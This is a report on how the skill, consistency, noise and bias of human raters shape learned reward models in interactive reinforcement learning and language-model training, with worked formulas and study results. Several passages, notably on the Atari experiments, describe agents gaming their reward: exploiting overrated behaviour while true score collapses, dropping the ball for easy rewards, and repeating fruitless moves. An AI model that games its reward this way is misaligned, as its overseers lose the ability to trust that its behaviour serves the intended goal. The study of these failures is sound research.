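# How the skill and consistency of human raters affect a learned reward model in interactive reinforcement learning

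## How human ratings become a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot body. The agent's actions earn numerical rewards, and training adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. Normally a designer writes the reward function beforehand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. In interactive reinforcement learning, people watch the agent while it trains and give feedback on its behaviour. Papers call these people evaluators, trainers, teachers, annotators or labelers; this report calls them all raters. Many systems use the feedback to fit a reward model, which predicts how good a piece of behaviour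 is, and then train the agent on the predictions.

Raters differ in how well they judge, so someone who recruits fifty people has to decide whether to train the agent with all fifty or only the best fifteen. The best fifteen supply cleaner ratings but fewer of them. Ji and Chen (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Pref-GUIDE*, and the better choice depended on how they combined the ratings. The reasons lie in how a rating comes to affect the agent's behaviour.

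### The training loop

Ji and Chen took their ratings from an earlier system, GUIDE. For that system, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited fifty adults with no training in the algorithms or the tasks. In one of the tasks, Find Treasure, the agent has to cross a partly hidden maze. The game gives it +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step, so the game's reward carries little information for most of an episode. The rater watches and hovers a mouse over a window, and the mouse's position sets a number between −1 and 1 at every step. The program adds that number to the game's reward, and the agent trains on the sum.

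Meanwhile a neural network, the reward model, trains on the record of behaviour and ratings until it can predict the ratings. After ten minutes the rater leaves, and the agent continues training on the network's predictions, with nobody present to correct them. Zhang and colleagues continued this way for another ten minutes, and Ji and Chen for fifty minutes in two of their three games.

Christiano and colleagues built a training loop in which the rater remains available throughout. Three processes run in parallel: the agent acts and trains on the predicted reward, the program picks pairs of short clips and sends them to a rater, and the program refits the reward model to all the answers so far. They designed the loop to save human time, because their agents needed far more experience than anyone could watch. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of it. They also found that collecting answers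 throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. GUIDE lacks this protection once the rater has left.

### Two kinds of feedback and their losses

Scalar feedback is a number given to one piece of behaviour, like the mouse position in GUIDE. Write $\tau_i$ for a piece of behaviour, $f_i$ for its rating and $r_\theta$ for the reward model with parameters $\theta$. The standard way to fit the model is to minimise the squared error:

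$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \left( r_\theta(\tau_i) - f_i \right)^2$$

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, multiply each term by a weight that allows for reaction time, so that a rating counts only towards behaviour between 0.2 and 4 seconds before it. (These weights concern timing. Weighting a rater by estimated reliability is a separate idea.)

When the same behaviour has received several ratings, the prediction that minimises squared error is their mean. If a rater gives a move +0.6 in the second minute and −0.2 in the ninth, that prediction is +0.2, a value the rater never gave.

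A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two pieces of behaviour is better. Here the reward model has no target number to hit. Its scores have to explain the choices, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(A)}}{e^{r_\theta(A)} + e^{r_\theta(B)}}$$

The fit minimises the cross-entropy loss, where $y = 1$ if the rater chose $A$, $y = 0$ if the rater chose $B$, and $y = 0.5$ for no preference:

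$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \left[ y_i \log P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1 - y_i) \log P(B_i \succ A_i) \right]$$

Suppose the model scores clip $A$ at 1 and clip $B$ at 0. The formula gives $P(A \succ B) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 0.73. If the rater picks $A$, the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater picks $B$, the loss is about 1.31 and training narrows the gap. Over many comparisons of the same pair, the scores settle where the predicted probability equals the share of choices that went to $A$, so a gap of 1 means raters choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

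Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same preference probability as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the zero point is arbitrary.

Under the bare formula, the predicted chance of a "wrong" answer also goes to zero as the gap grows, but people do make mistakes on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

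### What a rating refers to: TAMER and COACH

Both losses assume that a rating describes the behaviour the rater observes. Two early systems handled this assumption differently.

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns to predict the rater's ratings. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) assumes that the rater has a function $H(s,a)$, which assigns a rating to each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The agent learns an estimate $\hat{H}$ of this function and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not add up future ratings, because an attentive rater has already considered the action's long-term effects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) says that TAMER interprets feedback as samples of the optimal action-value function, which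 measures how good an action is if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Knox and Stone suspected that $H$ changes over time, since raters probably expect more as the agent improves, but they had not tested this.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a learner's earlier behavior affects how people rate its later actions. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain green cells, rating each step on a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly (straight through the green), passably (a needless detour) or well (the shortest allowed path), depending on the group. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The first step of that episode was the same for every group, but its mean rating was +9.8 from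 people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

Their system, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), accordingly reads a rating as a judgement relative to the agent's current policy $\pi$. The quantity is the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from following $\pi$ throughout. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the agent is bad and a negative one once the agent is good. COACH uses the rating directly in the policy update, so it needs no reward model. The deep-learning version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), replaces the advantage with a rating of −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop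 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that one variant converges if the feedback equals the advantage.

The dog experiment is good evidence that earlier behaviour affects ratings, but it is less clear whether ratings match the advantage. The passable dog was repeating its earlier behaviour, so its step had an advantage of about zero, yet the raters marked it well below zero. Each group also consisted of different people, so the experiment could not show whether any single rater would change a judgement.

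The difference between the two readings matters when judging a rater's consistency. A rater who always praises improvement is applying one fixed rule, but the same action gets a plus early and a minus later, and a reward model that sees only the action cannot fit both ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues built a small example in which the wrong reading undid a robot's training. They used TAMER to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards that summed to a large rating. Later they gave it one weaker reward for staying still. This lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the one for moving forward, and the robot drove off.

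### Skill, consistency, agreement, noise and bias

Skill, also called accuracy, is how often a rater's judgement matches the correct or intended one. Consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgement to the same or equivalent behaviour at different times. Agreement is how often different raters give the same judgement.

A rater in Find Treasure who mistakenly thinks the agent should stay safely near its starting point will always prefer a clip of the agent standing still to one of it exploring. This rater has 100% consistency and zero skill. Ten raters with the same misunderstanding would also agree perfectly with one another. A reward model fits such ratings easily because they don't conflict, and an agent trained with that model learns to stand still. A careless rater who is right seven times in ten would be far more useful. Consistency alone therefore doesn't prove that a rater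 is right, though inconsistency does prove that a rater is sometimes wrong when the question has one right answer.

Errors in ratings can include both noise and bias. Noise is random error, which tends to cancel when many ratings are combined. Bias shifts ratings in the same direction each time, so combining more of them doesn't remove it. If a piece of behaviour deserves a 0.4, a noisy rater might give it 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. A biased rater who gives it 0.7 each time will still average 0.7 after four thousand ratings.

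One word in the older literature needs care. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, use "consistency", written $C$, for the probability that a "right" or "wrong" label matches the optimal policy. That is skill in the sense just defined. Their method converts labels into the probability that an action is optimal, where $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones:

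$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

Two surplus "right" labels give a probability of 0.94 when the rater has $C = 0.8$, but only 0.60 when $C = 0.55$. At $C = 0.5$ the labels carry no information. Below 0.5 they are informative again, but in reverse, so the same two labels give 0.06 when $C = 0.2$. A rater who is nearly always wrong can therefore be a good source of information if the learner accounts for $C$. The squared-error and cross-entropy losses above do not include $C$, so a model fitted with them to such a rater's labels copies the reversed order.

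### Three outcomes that studies report

When a paper claims that better raters, or better handling of raters, improved the result, "the result" can mean any of several things.

Label accuracy is the share of ratings that are correct. Measuring it requires a correct answer to compare against, which a game score can supply. But Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist for tasks that depend on taste.

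Reward-model accuracy is how well the model's predictions match ratings or correct answers that it did not train on. Researchers can check this without training an agent, which Kaufmann and colleagues count among the benefits of a separate reward model. The choice between ratings and correct answers matters a good deal. Zhang and colleagues held out one trajectory in five and tested whether the network predicted the same person's ratings. A network trained by the rater who likes agents to stand still would do well on that test, even though the ratings reward the wrong behavior.

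The trained agent's performance is how well it does the task, measured for example by how many pins it knocks down or treasures it finds. This is usually what people care about, and raters affect it least directly.

More accurate labels may improve the reward model only a little if the errors they remove were noise that would have cancelled out anyway. A more accurate reward model also doesn't always produce a better agent. Suppose a TAMER-style agent chooses between two actions that deserve ratings of 0.5 and 0.4. If its reward model $\hat{H}$ predicts 0.9 and 0.8, the agent picks the better action even though both predictions are far off. If $\hat{H}$ predicts 0.44 and 0.46, its squared error is about 44 times smaller, but the agent picks the worse action. Knox and Stone pointed out more generally that $\hat{H}$ only has to put the actions in the right order.

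The agent's behaviour also changes during training, so a reward model that is accurate on behaviour like that in its data can be inaccurate on behaviour the agent discovers later. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution in language-model training, a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Without it, the agent may exploit the reward model's weaknesses rather than improve.

The gap can also help the agent. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned from fallible human comparisons did better on some tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that people's answers may produce a better-shaped reward, one that gives the agent more guidance along the way. Ji and Chen compared fifteen raters with fifty by the trained agent's game scores, so their results don't show whether the ratings or the reward models were more accurate in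 one group than in the other.

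## How rater mistakes change what the reward model learns

With enough labels, a reward model will still learn the right order of two clips from a rater who sometimes picks the wrong one, as long as the mistakes are random. When the mistakes tend to favor one kind of clip, or cluster in one kind of situation, extra labels make the model more confident in a wrong ranking.

### Random error keeps the order but shrinks the gap

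Let $P$ be the probability that a careful rater prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$. A less careful rater has the same preferences but reports the opposite one with probability $e$, whatever the clips show. This rater can report $A$ in two ways: by preferring $A$ and saying so, or by preferring $B$ and slipping. The probability of seeing a vote for $A$ is the sum of the two:

$$\tilde{P} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

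Subtracting one half from each side gives

$$\tilde{P} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the clip that careful raters favour still wins a majority, though a smaller one. This factor is the rater's edge. For a rater with accuracy $p = 1-e$, it equals $2p-1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for someone flipping a coin.

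When the true reward gap is 1, careful raters choose $A$ 73% of the time. Raters with a 20% error rate choose it 64% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.57 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Larger gaps shrink more. For a true gap of 4, the share falls from 98% to 79%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.32. At this error rate, the share stays below 80% for every pair, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39.

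The uneven shrinking can change what the agent does even when the model ranks every pair correctly. Suppose raters compare events with a clip in which nothing happens, and a big event is worth 4 while a small one is worth 1. An agent choosing between one big event and three small ones should take the big one. A model fitted to labels with 20% error predicts 1.32 for the big event and 0.57 for each small one, or 1.71 for three, so the agent takes the small ones.

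If $e$ is known, fitting $\tilde{P}$ to the labels instead of $P$ removes the distortion. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to $e = 0.05$ because half of random answers are right by luck. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same correction, $0.9P + 0.05$. But a single assumed error rate is correct only for raters who have that rate. For a rater with 20% error, this correction raises the fitted gap from 0.57 to 0.64, when the true gap is 1.

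Careful raters also waver over close calls, so a split vote is not always a mistake. $P$ already includes this wavering, and the reward model needs it to learn the size of a gap from the share of votes. Ibarz and colleagues noticed that a simulated rater that always picks the higher game score loses this information, because it gives 10 points against 11 the same label as 10 against 100.

A reward model fitted to scale ratings by squared error predicts the mean rating. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that such a model will still rank behaviours correctly when most individual ratings are wrong, provided that better behaviour gets a higher rating on average.

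### What one label is worth

Rater error also raises the number of labels needed to find the right order. For example, careful raters might split 55 to 45 on a close pair. With $n$ labels, the share of votes for $A$ has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The table gives the number of labels at which the expected majority share is two standard errors above one half.

| Error rate | Edge | Expected share for $A$ | Labels needed | Worth of one label |
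|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 55.0% | 400 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 54.0% | 625 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 53.0% | 1,111 | 0.36 |
| 35% | 0.3 | 51.5% | 4,444 | 0.09 |

The last column is the edge squared, and it follows from Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. Here the unknown is the reward gap $d$. Write $\sigma(d)$ for the Bradley-Terry probability, so that a label favours $A$ with probability $q = e + (1-2e)\sigma(d)$. The information in one label is

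$$I(d) = \frac{q'(d)^2}{q(1-q)} = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,\sigma(d)^2\,(1-\sigma(d))^2}{q(1-q)}$$

At a near-tie, $\sigma$ and $q$ are both close to one half, so the expression reduces to $(1-2e)^2/4$. A perfect label has information $1/4$ there, so a noisy label has a fraction $(1-2e)^2$ of that information.

A label's value grows with the square of how far the rater's accuracy is above 50%. Raters who are right 80% and 65% of the time are 30 and 15 percentage points above 50%, so one label from the first is worth about four from the second.

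Mistakes remove more information when the two options are not close to tied. At a true gap of 3, labels with a 10% error rate carry 24% of the information in perfect labels, and labels with a 20% error rate carry 9%. When the gap is this large, a careful rater rarely prefers the weaker option, and the frequency of those rare choices is the only evidence of the gap's size. If a rater makes a mistake one time in five, those choices are hard to distinguish from the mistakes.

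A reward model's training data seldom includes hundreds of labels for the same pair, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. Liu and colleagues show how this works in the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the behaviour. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the difference in features between the two options. Every label that involves a given feature helps set its weight, so correct labels on one pair can offset random mistakes on another.

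All these figures assume that slips are independent and that $e$ is the same for every pair and constant over time. The second assumption fails if a rater's standards drift during a session.

### Mistakes that more data only confirms

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, drop the assumption of a constant error rate. They write $\rho(x)$ for the chance that the label on item $x$ is wrong, and split the expected training loss on that item into two parts:

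$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{correct}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

Correct ratings pull the reward model's prediction towards the correct label, and mistaken ratings pull it towards the wrong one. For a yes-or-no label, the model learns the wrong label wherever $\rho(x)$, the probability that a rater mislabels item $x$, is above one half. Collecting more labels on the same kind of item doesn't help, because the new labels have the same error rate.

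Two raters who are each right on 90% of pairs can produce different reward models. One might make mistakes at random. The other might be right about everything except clips of the agent at a locked door, which make up a tenth of the pairs, and rank all of those backwards by mistaking rattling the handle for progress. With enough labels, a reward model trained on the first rater's choices ranks every behaviour correctly, but one trained on the second's assigns a high reward to rattling the handle.

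Training then amplifies the second rater's mistake. The agent looks for behaviour with high predicted reward, so it finds the door and stays there. Behaviour that appeared in only a tenth of the labelled clips is now most of what the agent does. Asking the same rater for fresh labels doesn't help, because nearly all the new clips show the door and the rater misjudges them too. Another rater might correct the mistake, unless many raters share it.

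### Two older experiments: Atari labels and robot advice

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of random rater mistakes in nine Atari games. Their agents began by imitating an expert player and then trained on a reward model fitted to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs a program supplied the comparisons by reading the game's score, so the researchers could set its error rate. They also hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The contractors misjudged 5–10% of pairs.

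When the program erred at that rate, the agents' final scores suffered little in most games. This roughly matches the information formula, which implies that on close pairs, a 5–10% error rate loses about as much information as discarding 19–36% of the labels. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where the same error rates did serious damage. Points are so rare in that game that many pairs of clips contain none, and the model learns nothing from those pairs about what earns points. The errors probably did so much harm because there were too few informative labels to outweigh even a small number of false ones.

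In most games, agents trained on the contractors' labels did about as well as agents trained on the program's labels. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the rater favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored points, so random slips don't explain the losses there. The agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. The rater also liked clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Those labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent repeats a fruitless movement for the reward attached to it.

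These preferences all make sense. Hitting the ball usually does lead to points, and the researchers think a similar habit helped the agent in Beamrider. The comparison between human and simulated labels is limited, since it rests on a single human run in the games where the researchers examined the reward model closely, but it is still useful. Random error at a rate of 5–10% did almost no harm in most games, while a mild and reasonable-looking bias changed the agent's goal.

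Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward models from their best runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated. When labelling continued during training, this never lasted, because the exploit soon appeared in the clips and received unfavourable labels. This correction requires a rater who recognises the exploit as bad and who, unlike the raters in GUIDE, is still giving feedback.

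Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, varied the amount and quality of advice given to a simulated robot. The robot had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way, and a second program that had already learned the task sometimes told it which of seven actions to take. They use "consistency" to mean the share of advice that was correct, which is a measure of skill. When the robot received advice a quarter of the time, and 75% or 80% of that advice was correct, it did no better than it did without advice. At 95% it did almost as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference at any level of correctness, and at 75% it slightly lowered the reward.

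The correctness of the advice mattered far more than the amount here, but the 80% break-even point doesn't apply to reward models. The robot acted on each piece of advice immediately instead of averaging the good with the bad, so a single wrong action, such as reaching for the sponge with the cup still in its hand, could end the attempt with a penalty. A reward model averages its labels, so it can still learn from a rater who is right 80% of the time. Ignoring some of the advice was a crude substitute for averaging. Cruz and colleagues found that when the advice was poor, robots that ignored three quarters of it did better than robots that always followed it.

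Their advisers also differed in where they made mistakes. One, a specialist, had almost always cleaned the table by the shortest route and averaged a reward of 0.11 per attempt. Another had explored both possible routes about equally and averaged slightly less than zero. Robots advised by the second learned faster and ended with more reward, because the specialist had learned little about what to do in situations off its usual path, and learners often get into those situations. The advisers were programs and the task had only 53 states, so this is weak evidence about people, but it does show that an adviser with a good overall record can still advise badly in situations that learners reach.

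### Noise experiments from 2026

Kharyal and colleagues asked whether the choice of loss changes how much a given amount of rating noise harms the reward model. In their setting, a rater sorts clips into ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good. An older method, rating-based reinforcement learning, gives each class its own interval of predicted reward and pushes every clip towards the middle of its interval. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted reward. It then penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class, so only the order of the predicted rewards matters.

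On a simulated pendulum, the researchers moved a chosen share of the ratings one class up or down at random. With 80% of its ratings moved, R4 trained agents about as good as those the older method trained with 10% moved. This kind of noise is relatively easy to tolerate because one-class errors that are equally likely to go up or down leave the average rating roughly unchanged, so better clips still get higher ratings on average. The researchers say that ratings biased enough to reverse that order would make the method fail.

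Pan and colleagues ran a similar test on language-model data. They took three public datasets in which people or AI models had scored responses, reduced the scores to good or bad, and flipped 20% of the training labels but none of the test labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content, ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 0.089. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar responses and leaves out the share of labels that fits worst. Its error was 0.057, and with only 5% of labels flipped it was 0.052, so the amount of noise made little difference to SelectiveRM.

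They then trained language models on these reward models and measured how often they handled harmful requests safely. On the HarmBench test, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for another. Gains on a toxicity test were larger, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.784 to 0.820. Reducing the reward model's error by about a third therefore raised these scores by one to five points. The method treats a label as suspect when it clashes with what the model predicts for similar responses. If a rater makes the same mistake on all of those responses, the model can learn the mistake, and the wrong labels will then match its predictions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss errors that look like a systematic pattern.

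Randomly flipped labels only approximate human error, because people don't make mistakes at random. Kharyal and colleagues so also collected ratings from eight people, who watched clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher), a one-legged robot hopping (Hopper), or both. The researchers used 100 ratings from each person for each task, and trained separate reward models and agents on each person's ratings. The raters chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same game score.

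Despite this, R4 agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings. In Reacher, where scores closer to zero are better, R4 reached −27.7 with human ratings and the older method reached −44.6. With simulated ratings, R4 reached −19.9 and the older method −39.1. These figures are only roughly comparable because the simulated set had equal numbers of clips in every class and the human sets did not. Still, the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a program rated the clips.

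This is encouraging about ordinary human inconsistency, at least under favourable conditions. Seven of the eight people worked in computing or AI. The raters had read a description of good and bad behaviour, practised first, and could skip any clip they were unsure about. Each reward model also learned from only one person, so nobody had to combine ratings from one person's 4-class scale with another's 12-class scale.

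### How many labels in real datasets are wrong

These results matter more for working systems when raters err often. Pan and colleagues estimated how often raters erred in five public datasets used to train language models. They ran Cleanlab, a program that flags each label that disagrees with the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
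|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two large figures need care because a flag means only that a label was unlikely according to a classifier. The rater or the classifier may have been wrong, or the two responses may have been so close that either answer was reasonable. Pan and colleagues conclude that noise is pervasive and call the highest rates severe corruption. But in their note on the method, they say only that flagged items potentially contain noise, and they don't report having people check them.

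The format of the data could also inflate the count. Pan and colleagues' method scores responses one at a time, but the labels in HH-RLHF record which of two responses a person preferred. If they turned each comparison into one "good" response and one "bad" one, many flags would be false alarms, because a response can be preferred to a worse one and still look poor on its own.

If these figures were rates of random error, a label on a close pair would carry about 5% of the information in a perfect label at 39% error, and 0.2% at 47.8%. Such a rate can be checked against labels held back from training. If 39% of labels were random flips, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the held-back labels. If a model matches clearly more than that, the true rate of random error is lower.

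The small figures don't prove that the raters were skilled, either. Cleanlab flags labels that break the pattern in the rest of the data. If raters consistently prefer long answers to correct ones, the classifier learns that preference too, and Cleanlab doesn't flag those labels. The 5–10% that Ibarz and colleagues reported is easier to interpret because every label can be checked against the game's score, which doesn't depend on the ratings.

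## How a rater's skill and consistency are measured

Most projects have to estimate a rater's quality by comparing some answers with a reference, asking the same question twice, comparing raters with one another, or testing people before they start. Few can check every label against a game's score, as Ibarz and colleagues could. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recounts how Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, distinguished accuracy, stability and reproducibility in such data. These correspond to skill, consistency and agreement between raters.

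### Comparison with reference answers

To check a rater's accuracy, a researcher mixes items with known answers into the rater's ordinary work, without saying which they are, and counts how many the rater gets right. If the ratings are scalar, the researcher can also estimate the rater's bias from the average difference from the reference answers, and the noise from the scatter around that average. For example, a rater who gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 to clips with reference ratings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 has a bias of +0.3 and no noise.

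A bias that all raters share cannot be detected without a reference to compare their answers with. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, treats each answer as the sum of the true value, the worker's own bias and random error. In this model, the answers would be the same if every bias were 0.3 higher and every true value 0.3 lower. Metz and colleagues also conclude that measuring bias in feedback to a learning agent requires a reference set.

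Overall accuracy can make a useless rater look good when most items have the same correct label. Ipeirotis (2011) described a worker who labelled nearly every website G (harmless) rather than X (adult), and so was right on 99.9% of the G sites but only 0.8% of the X sites. If 95 of 100 reference sites were G, this worker would score 95%. Averaging the two rates instead gives 50.4%, about the same as random guessing. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) score raters with this kind of average over three labels, "first is better", "second is better" and "tie", but they infer the correct labels from the raters' own answers.

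The reference answers also come from people, who can be wrong. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) used the majority vote of three people as the "gold" label for pairs of chatbot answers, and picked the label at random when all three people disagreed.

Suppose 10% of the references for two-way choices are wrong. If a rater's mistakes are unrelated to those of the person who wrote the references, a perfect rater scores 90% and a rater who is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so the better rater still scores higher. Shared mistakes distort the scores more. If the person who wrote the references mistakenly counts rattling a locked door's handle as progress, a rater who makes the same mistake gains points on those items and a careful rater loses them.

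*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses catch items, pairs in which the two responses are identical, so the correct answer is certain and doesn't depend on the author's judgement. However, these items mostly detect raters who aren't reading. Ordinary reference items have a milder form of this problem because authors tend to choose items whose answers they are sure of, and those are often easy. A rater's score on them can therefore overstate how well the rater judges close pairs.

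### How many checked items a score needs

A score on a few checked items is an estimate with a sampling error. For a rater who gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a rater gets 75% of 40 items correct, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 40}$, or about 7 percentage points, so the rater's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 61% to 89%. The value of a label on a close pair is the square of the rater's edge (accuracy minus error rate), so one label from this rater could be worth anywhere from 5% to 60% of a perfect label.

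Comparing two raters takes more items, because both scores have errors. For raters with true accuracies of 75% and 65%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.35}{n}}$$

Telling these two raters apart takes $n = 166$ checked items each, if the 10-point gap must equal two standard errors of the difference, or 5 points each. With only 40 items each, the weaker rater does at least as well as the stronger one about one time in five.

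This matters most when a project keeps its top scorers. For example, a project might test fifty raters whose true accuracies are normally distributed, with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and keep the fifteen who score highest.

| Checked items per rater | Average test score of the chosen fifteen | Their average true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 73% |
| 170 | 77% | 75% |
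| Unlimited | 76% | 76% |

After the 40-item test, the chosen fifteen raters seem to be 10 points better than the whole group, but they are really about 3 points better. Their high scores came partly from skill and partly from luck, and the luck won't carry over to a second test. They would average about 73% on that test even if nobody had become tired or careless, so the drop wouldn't show that the raters had got worse.

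More checking leaves less time for new labels. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best compromise for numerical estimates such as prices. Each worker answers $L$ items, of which $k$ have known answers. The researcher estimates each worker's bias from the $k$ items, subtracts it from the other answers, and averages the results. The expected squared error is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{L-k}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

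The best $k$ is close to the square root of $L$. For a worker who answers 100 items, it is 9, or about 15 if workers also differ in how noisy they are. These numbers minimise the error of the combined estimate, where mistakes about individual workers partly cancel. They are far too small to tell whether a particular person is a 75% or a 65% rater.

### Repeated items

A researcher can measure consistency without knowing the correct answers, by showing a rater the same item again and computing how often the judgement stays the same, or how far a scalar rating moves. The usual precautions are to leave some time between the two showings, hide the earlier answer and swap the order of the two options. Papers use many names for the result. Metz and colleagues list "accuracy", "repeatability", "consistency" and "reliability" among the terms in the literature for what they call precision, so it's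 worth checking what a paper computed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether raters repeat their own judgements. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of them written with access to their personal details. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time, or 74% when their first judgement had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option, rather than to the other answer.

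The researchers therefore kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward-model experiments. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weak because the difference between 34 of 46 and 17 of 29 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The changed answers don't show a lack of skill, because nobody else can say which answer these people should have preferred.

When each pair does have one correct answer, repetition sets limits on skill. Suppose a rater has accuracy $p$ on every pair and answers independently each time. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate is

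$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 2p - 1 = \pm\sqrt{2c-1}$$

If all pairs are equally hard, a rater who repeats 68% of choices has an edge of 0.6 or −0.6, which means being right 80% or 20% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, overall accuracy can be anywhere between those two values. This range widens as consistency rises, from exactly 50% at a repeat rate of 50% to anywhere from 0% to 100% at a repeat rate of 100%.

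A rater can also consistently apply the wrong criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". They point out that consistency checks don't detect this and suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the question.

A person's ratings of the same content can vary widely. In PRISM, a public dataset of scores for chatbot answers, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded versions of the same request for help with sabotaging a nuclear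 reactor. Across 281 such comparisons of one person's scores, 17% differed by more than 30 points.

Choosing raters for consistency can also shift the average judgement. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half, so a project that kept only consistent raters would end up with stricter ones. Part of this link may exist because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary.

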